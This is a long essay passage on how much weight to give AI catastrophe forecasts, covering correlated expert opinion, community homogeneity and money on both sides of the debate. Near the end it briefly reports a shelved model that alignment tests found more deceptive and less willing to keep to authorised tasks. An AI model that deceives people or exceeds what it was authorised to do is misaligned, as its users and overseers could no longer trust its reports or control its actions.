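The winners don't seem to have changed the funder's estimates much. When a reader asked, Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view and that he wouldn't interpret the entries as having moved the judges "a ton". Some readers blamed the essays for this. One said it was obvious, even without looking at interest rates, that markets weren't expecting transformative AI. Another pointed out that Bates had combined the forecasts in a way that produced a low headline figure, though their ordinary average was 9.7%.

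One would expect small changes of mind if the arguments were weak, but also if the judges had already heard such arguments and found them unpersuasive. The contest was also small. If all 135 entries had been sceptical and each had taken a month, they would have added about eleven years of work to the sceptical side. In the example above, that would raise the number of sceptical arguments from 10 to 19 and lower the reader's estimate from 41% to 31%, still far above 5%.

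### Deferring at a discount

Most people will neither enter contests nor read the whole literature. In the comments on Sempere's essay, an employee of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, described how they dealt with this. They listened to people who know a lot about AI and give high estimates, found their arguments fairly persuasive, and arrived at a lower but still substantial figure. They then reduced it to about 5% because of worries like Sempere's. They called this deferring "at a discount", and thought his essay should have little effect on people who had already allowed for such problems. That is right, because cutting the 5% again after reading the essay would count the same doubts twice.

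One drawback, according to the same commenter, is that discounting encourages experts to exaggerate. The listener whose own estimate is 4%, and who gives an expert's 20% a quarter of the weight, ends at 8%. An expert who wants her to end at 20% has to say 68%. Once she learns that experts do this, she has reason to give them even less weight, and an honest expert who says 20% will then hardly move her. Sceptics have a similar incentive to say one in a million if they expect listeners to average their figures with alarming ones.

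Another commenter agreed that the incentive could exist but did not see it operating. A listener can weaken the incentive by asking experts for predictions that can soon be checked, because exaggerating those would damage the experts' credibility.

A different reader questioned the 5% figure, suspecting that people use it to mean "can't rule it out". The reader argued that estimates of the factors involved vary by many orders of magnitude, and asked why so few people say 0.1%. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, has made the related observation that the existential risks that worry the community most tend to be the hardest to analyse. When people first hear of such a danger, they may reasonably give something like a 10% chance that it will lead to disaster by default. If that figure is right, then in nine cases out of ten a full understanding of the danger would reassure them. Dangers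 that nobody can analyse stay at 10%, so they become the top concerns as estimates for the others fall. This explains why AI might still look alarming after years of study. But it gives no reason to go below 10% unless the first estimate was too high, which depends on how often dangers that initially seem this serious turn out to be real.

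## What agreement within a homogeneous community is worth

Someone who defers even partly to people worried about AI has to decide how much their agreement adds. If those people all see the world in much the same way, agreement among a hundred of them may be little more evidence than agreement between two. The best-known complaint about this homogeneity came from inside existential risk studies, the academic field concerned with human extinction and global catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021) argues that the field depends on an unusual set of moral beliefs. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

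### Unusual values and the probability of catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp call the field's original and most influential outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think it would be good for people to develop into beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, so every additional happy life is a gain. Strong longtermists think that effects on the very distant future should settle at least some decisions. Together these beliefs imply that the future is immensely valuable. Bostrom has estimated that if our descendants settled our part of the universe and filled it with computers, they could run about 10³⁸ simulated minds per century.

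The combination is probably rare. In one survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. But Cremer and Kemp accept that an approach being unrepresentative "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". They object to a small and powerful minority deciding which risks everyone should run.

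None of this makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Someone could accept or reject all three beliefs and put the chance of AI killing everyone at either 0.1% or 20%. People who hold the beliefs also have little need for a high estimate. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives, so a total utilitarian could justify working on AI at 0.1%, though a higher figure might help persuade others.

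Values can still change a risk estimate by changing what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". On that definition, people who lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 4% chance that AI kills everyone, a 3% chance that it permanently takes control from people, and a 5% chance that governments frightened by AI end technological progress for good. Her estimate is 4% if she counts only extinction, 7% if she adds loss of control, and 12% on Bostrom's definition, although her predictions are the same in each case. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be, which would prevent this confusion.

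Some of Cremer and Kemp's complaints do concern probability. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years. They say his figure relies on a survey of machine learning researchers that is a doubtful guide to the question. They also think the field favours speculative dangers because nobody can yet rule them out, whereas data limit what people can claim about climate change. If they are right, estimates for AI may be too high. But they give no estimate of their own and don't conclude that AI is safe. They criticise Ord for recommending research into safe advanced AI instead of delaying or stopping its development, and call building it "a particularly existentially risky course of action".

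### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader charge against a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are mostly older movements that hoped technology would transform humanity. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises their argument. They trace the drive to build human-level AI to Anglo-American eugenics, say that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people building it, and accuse those people of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

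Even if Gebru and Torres are right that the TESCREAL ideologies descend from eugenics, rejecting high estimates of AI existential risk for that reason would be the genetic fallacy. They also apply the TESCREAL label both to people who expect AI to bring utopia and want to build it quickly and to people who expect it to kill everyone. If the same background produces both views, that background alone doesn't show that the second group's estimates are too high.

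Both groups believe that AI will become powerful enough to transform or end civilisation. If they are wrong, that would cast doubt on their hopes as well as their fears, as with the comparison with religion. The only way to test this belief is to look at what AI can do, and progress since Gebru and Torres coined the term in 2023 has made it more plausible.

The label "TESCREAL" may also exaggerate how much these people have in common. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether it tells us anything, and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has said he has never met a cosmist. Anyone who wants to count the seven movements as a single source would need evidence that their members make the same mistakes about AI.

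### When members keep their doubts private

Agreement is also worth less if people who disagree say nothing. When *Democratising Risk* came out, Cremer wrote that it was the 28th version, that more than 20 people had reviewed it, and that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. By her account, some people tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. She did not know whether that fear was justified. She also said that many effective altruists had judged the paper on its arguments, and that others thanked the pair privately but didn't want their names associated with it. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied that he was sorry about their experience and wanted to fund in-depth criticism.

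This is one side's account of one paper, which was mainly about values and methods. Still, the account describes how a community could look more united than it is. If people hide their doubts about AI estimates for similar reasons, published estimates will be closer together than private ones. An anonymous survey could check this, and might also find people whose private estimates are higher than their colleagues'.

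In May 2023 the two institutes held a workshop on widening the field. *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman et al., 2023) sets out what 18 of the researchers who attended wanted, which was a greater variety of methods, disciplines and ethical views, and less concentration of funding decisions. Two of its four reasons concern accuracy: evidence is so sparse that it is prudent to pursue several approaches, and disagreement produces new ideas. The other two are that broad coalitions are politically useful and that nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right.

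The signatories expect pluralism to cause more conflict and make quick agreement in the field harder. This helps outsiders, because agreement that is harder to reach is better evidence. Several readers doubted that the signatories wanted every kind of difference. One argued that if differences were a strength, the field should want many more Trump supporters, and that in practice calls for pluralism favour the usual concerns of the left.

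### Which similarities could bias a forecast

The most recent detailed figures are from 2024. Of the 2,078 effective altruists who answered that year's survey of the movement, 69% were men, 75% were white, 70% leaned left and 4.5% leaned right. Their median age was 31, and nearly half were vegan or vegetarian. The survey had no question about religion, but in *EA Survey 2022* about 80% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on about 125 alignment researchers. About 84% were men, most were under 30, about 55% were politically progressive, and four were conservative. Nearly all had responded to a post on LessWrong, so the sample may overstate how close the field is to that site.

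A similarity among people makes their agreement weaker evidence only if it leads them to make the same mistakes about the question. Being vegan, for example, seems unlikely to do this. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that demographic differences had little to do with how highly respondents to the 2024 survey ranked AI risk and other causes. Involvement in the movement predicted their priorities far better, and the most involved respondents ranked AI risk higher. Contact with the community may persuade people, or people who already fear AI may become more involved. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and it measured priorities, not probabilities.

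Shared reading is a more likely source of common error, because if a few influential books leave out a consideration, everyone's estimate may omit it too. Shared training can also cause common errors, since people who have studied philosophy or computer science may think carefully about an AI system but only crudely about the institutions around it. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field neglects disaster research, which examines how exposed and vulnerable people are and how they respond, as well as the hazard itself. That research might lower an estimate by drawing attention to ways of recovering, or raise it by showing how one failure causes others.

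Friends influence one another too, even when they misjudge what the others think. Most of the researchers in the survey by Berg and colleagues did not expect human-level AI within five years but thought their colleagues did, so anyone who adjusted their forecast to fit in was moving toward a view that most of the group didn't hold. A common funder may also make the community's views more alike by supporting people who already agree.

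### How a hundred people can count as two

Suppose each forecaster's error has two parts, one that everyone in the group shares and one that is theirs alone. Let σ² be the variance of a forecaster's error, which measures its typical size, and let ρ be the proportion of that variance due to the shared part. Then ρ is also the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. Averaging *n* forecasts reduces the individual part but leaves the shared part as it was:

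*variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n*

With independent forecasters, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent forecasters who would be as accurate as the group:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 10 people count as | 100 people count as | 1,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
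| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent opinions in a group can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between members' judgments, so at a correlation of 0.5 a group of any size counts as at most two independent people. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for people who forecast AI catastrophe.

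The earlier listener starts with a 5% probability that the risk is high and gives an expert's alarm a likelihood ratio of 4. A hundred independent alarms would make her practically certain. If the experts are so similar that their hundred alarms count as two independent ones, the combined ratio is about 4 × 4, or 16, and she ends at 46%. If the experts are perfect copies, their alarms count as one and she ends at 17%. Similarity alone never returns her to 5%, because even perfect copies give her as much evidence as one expert would.

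### What diversity can add

A second formula shows how a crowd can be more accurate than its members:

*squared error of the crowd's average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity*

Diversity here means the average squared difference between each forecast and the crowd's average. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any set of forecasts. Each person's error is the difference between their forecast and the crowd's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. The cross terms cancel when we square and average these sums, because differences from an average always add up to zero.

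In the next table, suppose that the best possible estimate of the risk is 10%.

| Three forecasts (%) | Average forecast (%) | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 20, 22 | 20 | 103 | 3 | 100 |
| 2, 10, 30 | 14 | 155 | 139 | 16 |
| 20, 30, 70 | 40 | 1,367 | 467 | 900 |

The members of the second group are worse forecasters than those of the first, but their average is much better because their errors partly cancel. Cremer and Kemp rely on a similar result from the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page to conclude that gains from diversity "trump" gains from better individual judgement. That conclusion is too strong, because in the identity a unit of diversity offsets exactly one unit of individual error, and the third group is both the most diverse and the least accurate. Hong and Page's best-known model also concerns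 people solving a problem together who can all recognise a better solution once somebody finds it, whereas people forecasting an AI catastrophe can't recognise a better forecast so easily.

### The direction of the shared error

The first group's average would be exactly right if the best possible estimate were 20% instead of 10%, and much too low if it were 40%. Neither formula shows whether a shared error makes estimates too high or too low, so learning that a community is homogeneous can raise a listener's estimate as well as lower it.

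The techno-utopian outlook could bias people's estimates of a technology's danger in either direction. Habitually imagining how the technology might kill everyone could make them overestimate the danger, but hoping it will bring immortality gives them a reason to underestimate the danger. Cremer and Kemp suspect that this hope may explain why the field is more willing to restrict dangerous biology than AI.

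Personality is a slightly more plausible source of upward bias. Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. Neuroticism may raise their estimates of the risk, or it may only affect who finds the work appealing.

### Replies from the field's defenders

Specialised fields are seldom representative of the public. Few people care enough about volcanoes to study them, but that is no reason to ignore an eruption warning. One reader of *Democratising Risk* argued similarly that people exceptionally concerned about the distant future will naturally be overrepresented in a small field devoted to it, while other outlooks dominate elsewhere. This is a good defence of the field's unusual values but a weaker defence of its forecasts, because people who forecast human extinction can't learn from the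 event that they shared a mistake, as volcanologists can from an eruption.

Defenders can also point to disagreement within the community, such as the tenfold spread among the judges of Open Philanthropy's essay contest. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a survey of about 250 active effective altruists. Roughly 30% approved of the movement's shift towards long-term causes, and 35% did not. A researcher with data from larger surveys replied that the movement was divided and that its most engaged members gave AI risk a higher priority.

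Disagreement is evidence that members aren't simply copying one another, but it doesn't rule out a large shared error. Suppose the shared and individual parts of the error each have a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.5, a hundred people count as about two independent forecasters, and the variance of their average is 1.01. If the variance of the individual part grows to 9, the correlation drops to 0.1 and the hundred count as about nine, but the variance of their average rises to 1.09. The effective number goes up only because each forecaster is less accurate. An outsider can see how much the forecasts differ, but the shared error doesn't affect those differences.

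The spread of concern beyond the founding community is better evidence than agreement within it. Suppose ten people whose errors are independent of the group's, and of one another's, reach the same conclusion. A listener who weights everyone properly then has about twelve effective forecasters instead of two. If she simply averages all 110 people, she has only 2.4, because the original hundred get most of the weight. The newcomers are unlikely to be completely independent, since many met the argument in the same books, and people who find it absurd tend to leave without saying so. But someone who examines the argument with different training still adds some evidence. Hinton spent decades building neural networks, so his worry gives this listener more evidence than that of another young researcher recruited through LessWrong.

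Critics of the worried community also form clusters. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, comparing AI safety with AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased decisions. Of the co-authorship links that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. Across both camps, 83.1% of links stayed within a camp, compared with about half under random pairing.

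The two communities are less separate than these numbers suggest. The numbers are consistent with one another only if the calculation leaves out authors who worked on both subjects, and those authors made up 51% of everyone with at least two papers. Not all ethics researchers dismiss extinction risk, either. Roytburg and Miller note that the 2023 call for a pause in AI research had broad support in both communities, although people can want a pause because of present harms.

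Critics such as Gebru also belong to a community with its own conferences, reading and friendships. If a hundred safety researchers who fear extinction count as about two independent opinions, so should a hundred ethics researchers who dismiss that fear, unless someone can show that the ethics researchers' errors are less correlated.

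## Money, status and other interests on both sides

A mistake that a whole group shares must have a cause, and critics of the people who warn about AI often suggest self-interest. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now runs an AI education company, lists five motives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to his newsletter's readers in 2024:

- AI companies can get governments to place heavy burdens on their competitors, including those who release their models openly.
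- Entrepreneurs can attract investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot.
- Frightening claims are a cheap way to get attention.
- A company or a legislator can pose as the saviour.
- New rules create customers for businesses that help others to comply. Ng alleges that a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law, had such a conflict of interest.

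Ng also describes how someone could become more alarmist without lying. They make a mild statement about the dangers of AI, get praised for it, make a stronger one, and then feel obliged to stay consistent. If this is common, people's risk estimates should rise after they become well known for giving them. Comparing their statements over time would test this, but Ng doesn't do so.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a harsher charge in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He borrows economists' comparison with the prohibition of alcohol in the United States. Baptists supported prohibition because they thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen argues that the AI debate has both kinds of people, and that the bootleggers win. He counts many professional safety researchers as bootleggers because they are "paid to be doomers".

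In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means shaping rules so that they serve a company instead of the public. Sacks was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Clark writes that something "fiendishly complex" is happening inside AI systems, that nobody can fully explain or predict it, and that this is very scary. Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

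In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks readers to imagine that Ford published a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and added that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. The comparison makes AI companies' warnings look absurd, but it also counts against the idea that they are marketing. Ford would never publish such a report, because its customers would buy a different truck. Warnings can help sell AI only if buyers and investors take danger as a sign of power, as Ng supposes they do.

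Regulatory capture can happen whether or not the danger is real, so the charge could be entirely true without showing that the danger is not. Andreessen grants this when he says that bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". His example is the American banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that the big banks turned the reform to their advantage and became much larger, but the crisis was still real. Andreessen also writes that impugning motives is not sufficient, and goes on to make the object-level argument that an AI has no more wants than a toaster.

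### Who gains when the risk looks small

People who sell AI or invest in it gain when the public thinks it is safe, so the charge of self-interest can also be made against those who say the risk is small. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He says the camp that wants to accelerate AI at all costs includes many people who build the models and, especially, venture capitalists who fund them. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists. Ng says he strongly favours open source, which strict rules might limit.

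Some of these interests are on the public record because American law requires companies to disclose their lobbying spending and political committees to disclose most of their donors. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists its main donors as Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $12.5 million each. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives the network's total for 2025.

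Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports two gifts from the company to the nonprofit Public First Action. Anthropic stipulated that its money not be used for elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), although a gift for other purposes can free the rest of a group's budget for election spending. Amodei, Anthropic's head, separately gave the network $1 million.

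The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to another Democrat who had also campaigned on AI safety.

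The table adds lobbying figures from POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* and digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, and an estimate of Meta's political funds from the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

| Money | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | July to September 2026 | $7.5 million | POGO |
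| Federal lobbying by Google | January to June 2026 | About $6.5 million | digi.no |
| Federal lobbying by Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $3.5 million | digi.no |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI | January to June 2026 | $2.2 million | digi.no |
| Funds raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates | 2025 | $50.8 million | Bloomberg |
| Funds in two Meta committees that were still dormant | To June 2026 | $65 million | *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* |
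| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | To September 2026 | $40 million | Earle |
| Spending by AI super PACs on seats in Congress | 2026 elections | $79 million | Stan |

The side that wants light regulation of AI has raised more money, but Anthropic has given to the other side, so one campaigner exaggerated in telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Philanthropists also fund safety research. Open Philanthropy, for example, invited proposals for technical work in February 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million on them.

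These sums are small compared with the interests at stake. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That is about a thousand times what the AI super PACs spent on the elections. Political spending also doesn't show what the donors believe about extinction, since an investor who put the risk at 10% might still prefer one national law to fifty state laws.

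### What each group's interest predicts

A person's interests help explain their estimate of the risk only if those interests predict what the person does better than honest belief does. Companies, nonprofits and academics need to be considered separately because they have different things to gain and lose.

A company that warned of catastrophe to burden its rivals would be expected to support rules that are expensive for them and cheap for itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. A law that requires what a company already does costs it little, which fits the charge that the warnings are meant to burden rivals. But Sacks had complained of harm to start-ups, and the main duties in the Californian law, which Anthropic supported, apply only to developers with revenue above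 $500 million a year. The rivals who have to comply can easily afford to. A company that sincerely feared catastrophe would also be likely to recommend precautions it had already tried, so Anthropic's support for the law does little to show which explanation is right.

OpenAI fits the capture theory less well. Its head, Sam Altman, has warned of catastrophe for years, so the theory predicts that the company's leaders would want heavy regulation, but its president is one of the largest donors to the campaign against it. An ordinary wish to sell products with little interference explains his donations better. If companies do slant their public statements for gain, the most likely result is a mixed message that AI is immensely powerful and the danger is serious, but their own company has it under control.

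An AI safety nonprofit that concluded AI was safe would lose its reason to exist, so its staff have an interest in a high estimate of the risk. How much each person depends on the money matters more here than the total amount. A campaigner who stopped believing in the danger would have to find another career, while an engineer at Anthropic could keep building AI in the same job. Many of the technical researchers could earn more at a company, so greed doesn't explain why they chose the work, though status might. If this interest shapes their work, nonprofits will find new dangers as old ones fade and will seldom publish good news. The AI Futures Project is a partial exception, since one of its researchers announced longer timelines in 2025, when shorter ones would have attracted more attention.

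Nonprofits also have an interest in pleasing their donors, which could affect what they say about particular companies. Anthropic's listing has made many of its employees rich, and some are likely to give to safety research. Yet the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a public attack on Anthropic the day before the listing. It evidently was not protecting that source of money, but attacking a company as reckless is consistent with an interest in raising alarm.

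*Academics.* A professor with a permanent post gets the same salary whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%. Academics have more to gain in grants and reputation, and which view benefits them depends on their subject. A specialist in AI safety benefits if people take the danger seriously, while a professor of machine learning may lose students and public support if people come to see the subject as a threat. Extreme views in either direction also attract attention. As one would expect, the academics whom journalists quote are more extreme than those who answer surveys. Yampolskiy's 99.99% and LeCun's dismissal are both far from the median survey answer of 5%. But this pattern would exist even if the desire for publicity had not influenced anyone's opinion, because journalists look for striking views and people with strong views volunteer them.

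### Whether the belief came before the interest

If someone held a view before they could profit from it, the profit didn't create the view. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He cannot have got the idea from the company's need for investors in the 2020s. Similarly, in 2015 Ng was already comparing worries about killer robots to worries about overpopulation on Mars, long before defenders of open source had SB-1047 to oppose.

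The check is less reliable for people who formed their belief at about the same time as they began to make a living from it. Yudkowsky has worked for MIRI since it was founded, so he has almost always had a stake in the debate. His early change from trying to build advanced AI to fearing it is more informative. Andreessen invested in technology long before he wrote about AI, so nobody can observe what he would have thought without that stake.

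People may also keep an old belief because of a newer interest. Someone who began to worry about AI in 2010 for good reasons might have stopped by now if their friends, salary and reputation did not depend on it. Ng describes roughly this when he writes about the pressure to be consistent. Valentine's critics could say the same about a sceptic who has mocked AI fears for a decade. So checking that a belief came before the interest can rule out that someone invented it for money, but not that the interest has made them keep it too long.

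### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Courts and historians tend to give a statement more credit when it harms the person who makes it. Hinton gave up his position at Google so he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He says he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back, but he didn't know that when he refused.

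Such a sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity. It removes the discount for financial interest, which in the running example raises the likelihood ratio of the speaker's alarm back to 4. It cannot raise the ratio further, because an honest expert with nothing to gain would still sometimes be wrong, and people have given up much more than shares for false beliefs.

The speaker also has to be giving something up at the time of speaking. Since resigning, Hinton has become the most famous person to warn about AI, and Kokotajlo runs an organisation whose influence depends on its forecasts, so both now have interests in what they say that they didn't have when they resigned. Some sacrifices also get more publicity than others. A researcher who resigns from an AI company because it seems reckless gets into the newspapers, while one who quietly leaves a safety nonprofit because the danger seems exaggerated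 probably doesn't. Cremer and Kemp, who lost friends and collaborators by criticising existential risk studies, deserve the same credit for sincerity as Kokotajlo.

When the head of an AI company puts the chance of disaster at 25%, it is hard to say whether he is speaking for or against his interest. The figure could frighten customers and provoke strict laws, but it could also impress investors. In such cases, Andreessen advises watching what people do.

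### Whether companies act as if they believed the warning

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of AI capability and the precautions each one required. GovAI explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the precautions in place before reaching the next level. This made its warnings somewhat more credible, because a pause would have cost it a great deal of money.

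Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections went ahead. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he thought saying so openly was more honest than quietly breaking them later.

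Anthropic could believe its own warnings and still keep building AI, because whether a company should keep building depends on how much difference it thinks its own participation makes, and hardly at all on how large it thinks the risk is. If its leaders believe that the chance of catastrophe is 25% if they stay in the race and 27% if they leave it to others, they should stay, even though they think the danger is enormous. If they believed that the chance was 1% if they stayed and 0.9% if they left, safety alone would be a reason to leave. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains individual behaviour in a similar way: an engineer may expect everyone to die and still think that their own work won't change the outcome.

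A company that cared only about money would give the same defence, and outsiders cannot observe the 27%, so Anthropic's decision to keep building is weak evidence about its beliefs. The withdrawal of the pledge is somewhat stronger evidence, since the pledge was the one part of the policy that would have been expensive for a company that was bluffing. A listener can reasonably give Anthropic's statements less weight than she did in 2025. However, the withdrawal is also an object-level reason to think the risk is higher. If a leading developer would once have stopped at a dangerous threshold and now will not, a catastrophe has become slightly more likely.

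In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety and others attacked Anthropic in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, of quietly weakening its pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. The word "quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced in a blog post. Sacks had made a similar accusation about lobbying a year earlier, although many of the signatories want far more regulation than he does.

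The signatories include Steven Pinker, who thinks the fear of extinction is misguided, and Nate Soares, who thinks extinction is nearly certain. People this far apart can agree that a company doesn't live up to its warnings, so their agreement isn't evidence for or against the warnings themselves. Some signatories have interests of their own. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) picks out Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open AI models, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Igor Babuschkin, another signatory, co-founded the rival developer xAI.

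Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal said the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. Holding back a finished model costs money, so OpenAI evidently takes such failures seriously. But the decision is very weak evidence of what its leaders think about extinction. A company that dismissed that risk might also have shelved the model, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

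The same question applies to people who say the risk is negligible. A developer who believed this could promise to compensate the victims of any AI catastrophe and expect to pay almost nothing. Developers who resist making this promise may privately doubt that the risk is negligible, or they may fear that courts would apply the promise to much smaller harms.

### How much money distorts drug research

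Nobody has measured how far interests shift estimates of AI risk, but medical researchers have spent decades measuring how far they shift the results of drug trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The review was done for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and uses the risk ratio, which is how often something happens in one group divided by how often it happens in the other.

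Sponsored studies reported that the product worked 1.27 times as often as other studies did (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and they drew favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reach a favourable conclusion about a drug, then about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones do. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions.

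More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials with mixed funding.

Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments as soundly as the others, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A careful reader who finds nothing wrong with a sponsored trial's methods may therefore still have reason to trust its conclusion less.

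To apply this to AI, suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent researchers favour a drug with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.2 if it doesn't. Half of their conclusions will be favourable, and sponsorship raises this to 67%. We can't tell from the risk ratio whether the extra favourable conclusions concern drugs that work or drugs that don't, which makes a large difference. The next table assumes that an AI expert with a stake in high estimates has the same bias as a drug company, and that the listener starts at 5%.

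| Effect of the interest | Chance of alarm if risk is high | Chance of alarm if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 17% |
| Extra alarms are equally common at high and low risk | 0.97 | 0.37 | 2.6 | 12% |
| All extra alarms are false | 0.8 | 0.54 | 1.5 | 7% |

A disinterested expert's alarm raises her estimate by about 12 percentage points. An interest as strong as a drug company's would justify reducing that increase by 5 to 10 points, which would still leave an increase of about 2 to 7 points.

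The same discount applies to reassurance. If a disinterested expert tells the same listener that the risk is low, her estimate falls from 5% to about 1%. If the expert has an interest in saying so, as a drug company would, the estimate should fall only to 2% or 3%.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, explains that drug companies usually design, run and analyse the trials they pay for, either themselves or through contractors. They can choose a weak treatment to compare theirs with, hire ghostwriters to draft the articles, and leave disappointing results unpublished. An academic who tells a journalist that the risk is 20% can do none of this, so the Cochrane figures may overstate how much to discount an individual's estimate. The figures are a better guide to the safety tests that AI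 companies run on their own models, because those companies also choose the tests and decide what to publish.

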